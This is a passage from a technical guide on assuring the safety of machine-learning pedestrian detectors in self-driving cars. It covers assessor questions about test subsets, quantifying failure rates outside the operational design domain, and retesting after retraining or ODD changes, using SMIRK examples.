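5. **Who chose the subsets, and when?** The list and the limits should be older than the results. The assessor should also ask for combinations of attributes, as the construction worker shows, and for the outcome of any search for unlisted weaknesses.
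6. **How many different people, places and days are in each subset?** The number of images does not answer this.
7. **What did the team do about each subset that failed or had too little data?** Possible answers include more data, a repair, another sensor or a smaller ODD. "Expected" is an explanation of a failure and still leaves the risk in place.
8. **How much has the team allowed for use outside the tested conditions?**

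Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to quantify the last of these. In their example, a stop-sign detector may fail in at most 0.2% of cases, with 99.99% confidence. A test on 100,000 images, treated as independent, then allows up to 148 misses. But some use may fall outside the tested conditions, for instance when a car approved for Germany crosses into France. If this is 0.05% of use, and the detector is assumed to fail every time, the failure rate within the tested conditions can be at most about 0.15%, and the test allows only about 105 misses. They also argue that wrong labels in the test data should count against the target, whereas most safety cases only mention them. The 0.05% is partly expert judgement, so an assessor should ask what happens if it is twice as high.

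### What to test again after a change

An assessor's approval covers one version of the software in one ODD. AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every later update. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) argues that AMLAS still focuses on development and does not fully cover systems that keep learning in use.

After retraining, the team has to measure every subset again, even those the new training data did not target, because training on more night images, for example, also changes the weights the network uses by day. A filter like SMIRK's needs retesting too, because the team fitted it to the old training data. The requirements, subset boundaries, checked labels and operational frequencies can usually stay the same.

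To see whether performance on a subset has become worse, the team should run both versions of the model on the same recordings and look at the pedestrians that only one version missed. Suppose a subset has 1,000 independent pedestrians, of which the old version missed 15 and the new one missed 23. If these results came from two separate samples, chance would produce an increase at least this large about 10% of the time, so the team might ignore it. But on the same pedestrians, the new version missed nine that the old one found, and found only one that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, at least nine of these ten disagreements would go against the new version only about 1% of the time.

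The team can use old recordings for this comparison, but it still has to test the limit itself on fresh ones. It should also decide beforehand how large a loss on a subset will block the release, since the overall miss rate may improve even when a subset gets worse, as it did for the retrained detector in the first example. Monitoring in the field, for example with CUBICS, may reveal such a loss, but only once the cars are on the road.

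The team also has to retest after changes outside the network. SMIRK's filter multiplied the misses for one figure by 48 without altering the detector.

If only the ODD changes, results for the old subsets can remain valid, as long as the conditions within them and the demands on the detector stay the same. A higher speed limit changes those demands. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in SMIRK's four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range of its requirements. At 100 km/h, it covers 111 metres, so the detector would have to work at distances currently outside the ODD. Beyond 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of images. Its recordings stop at about 100 metres, so there are no results for the remaining 11 metres.
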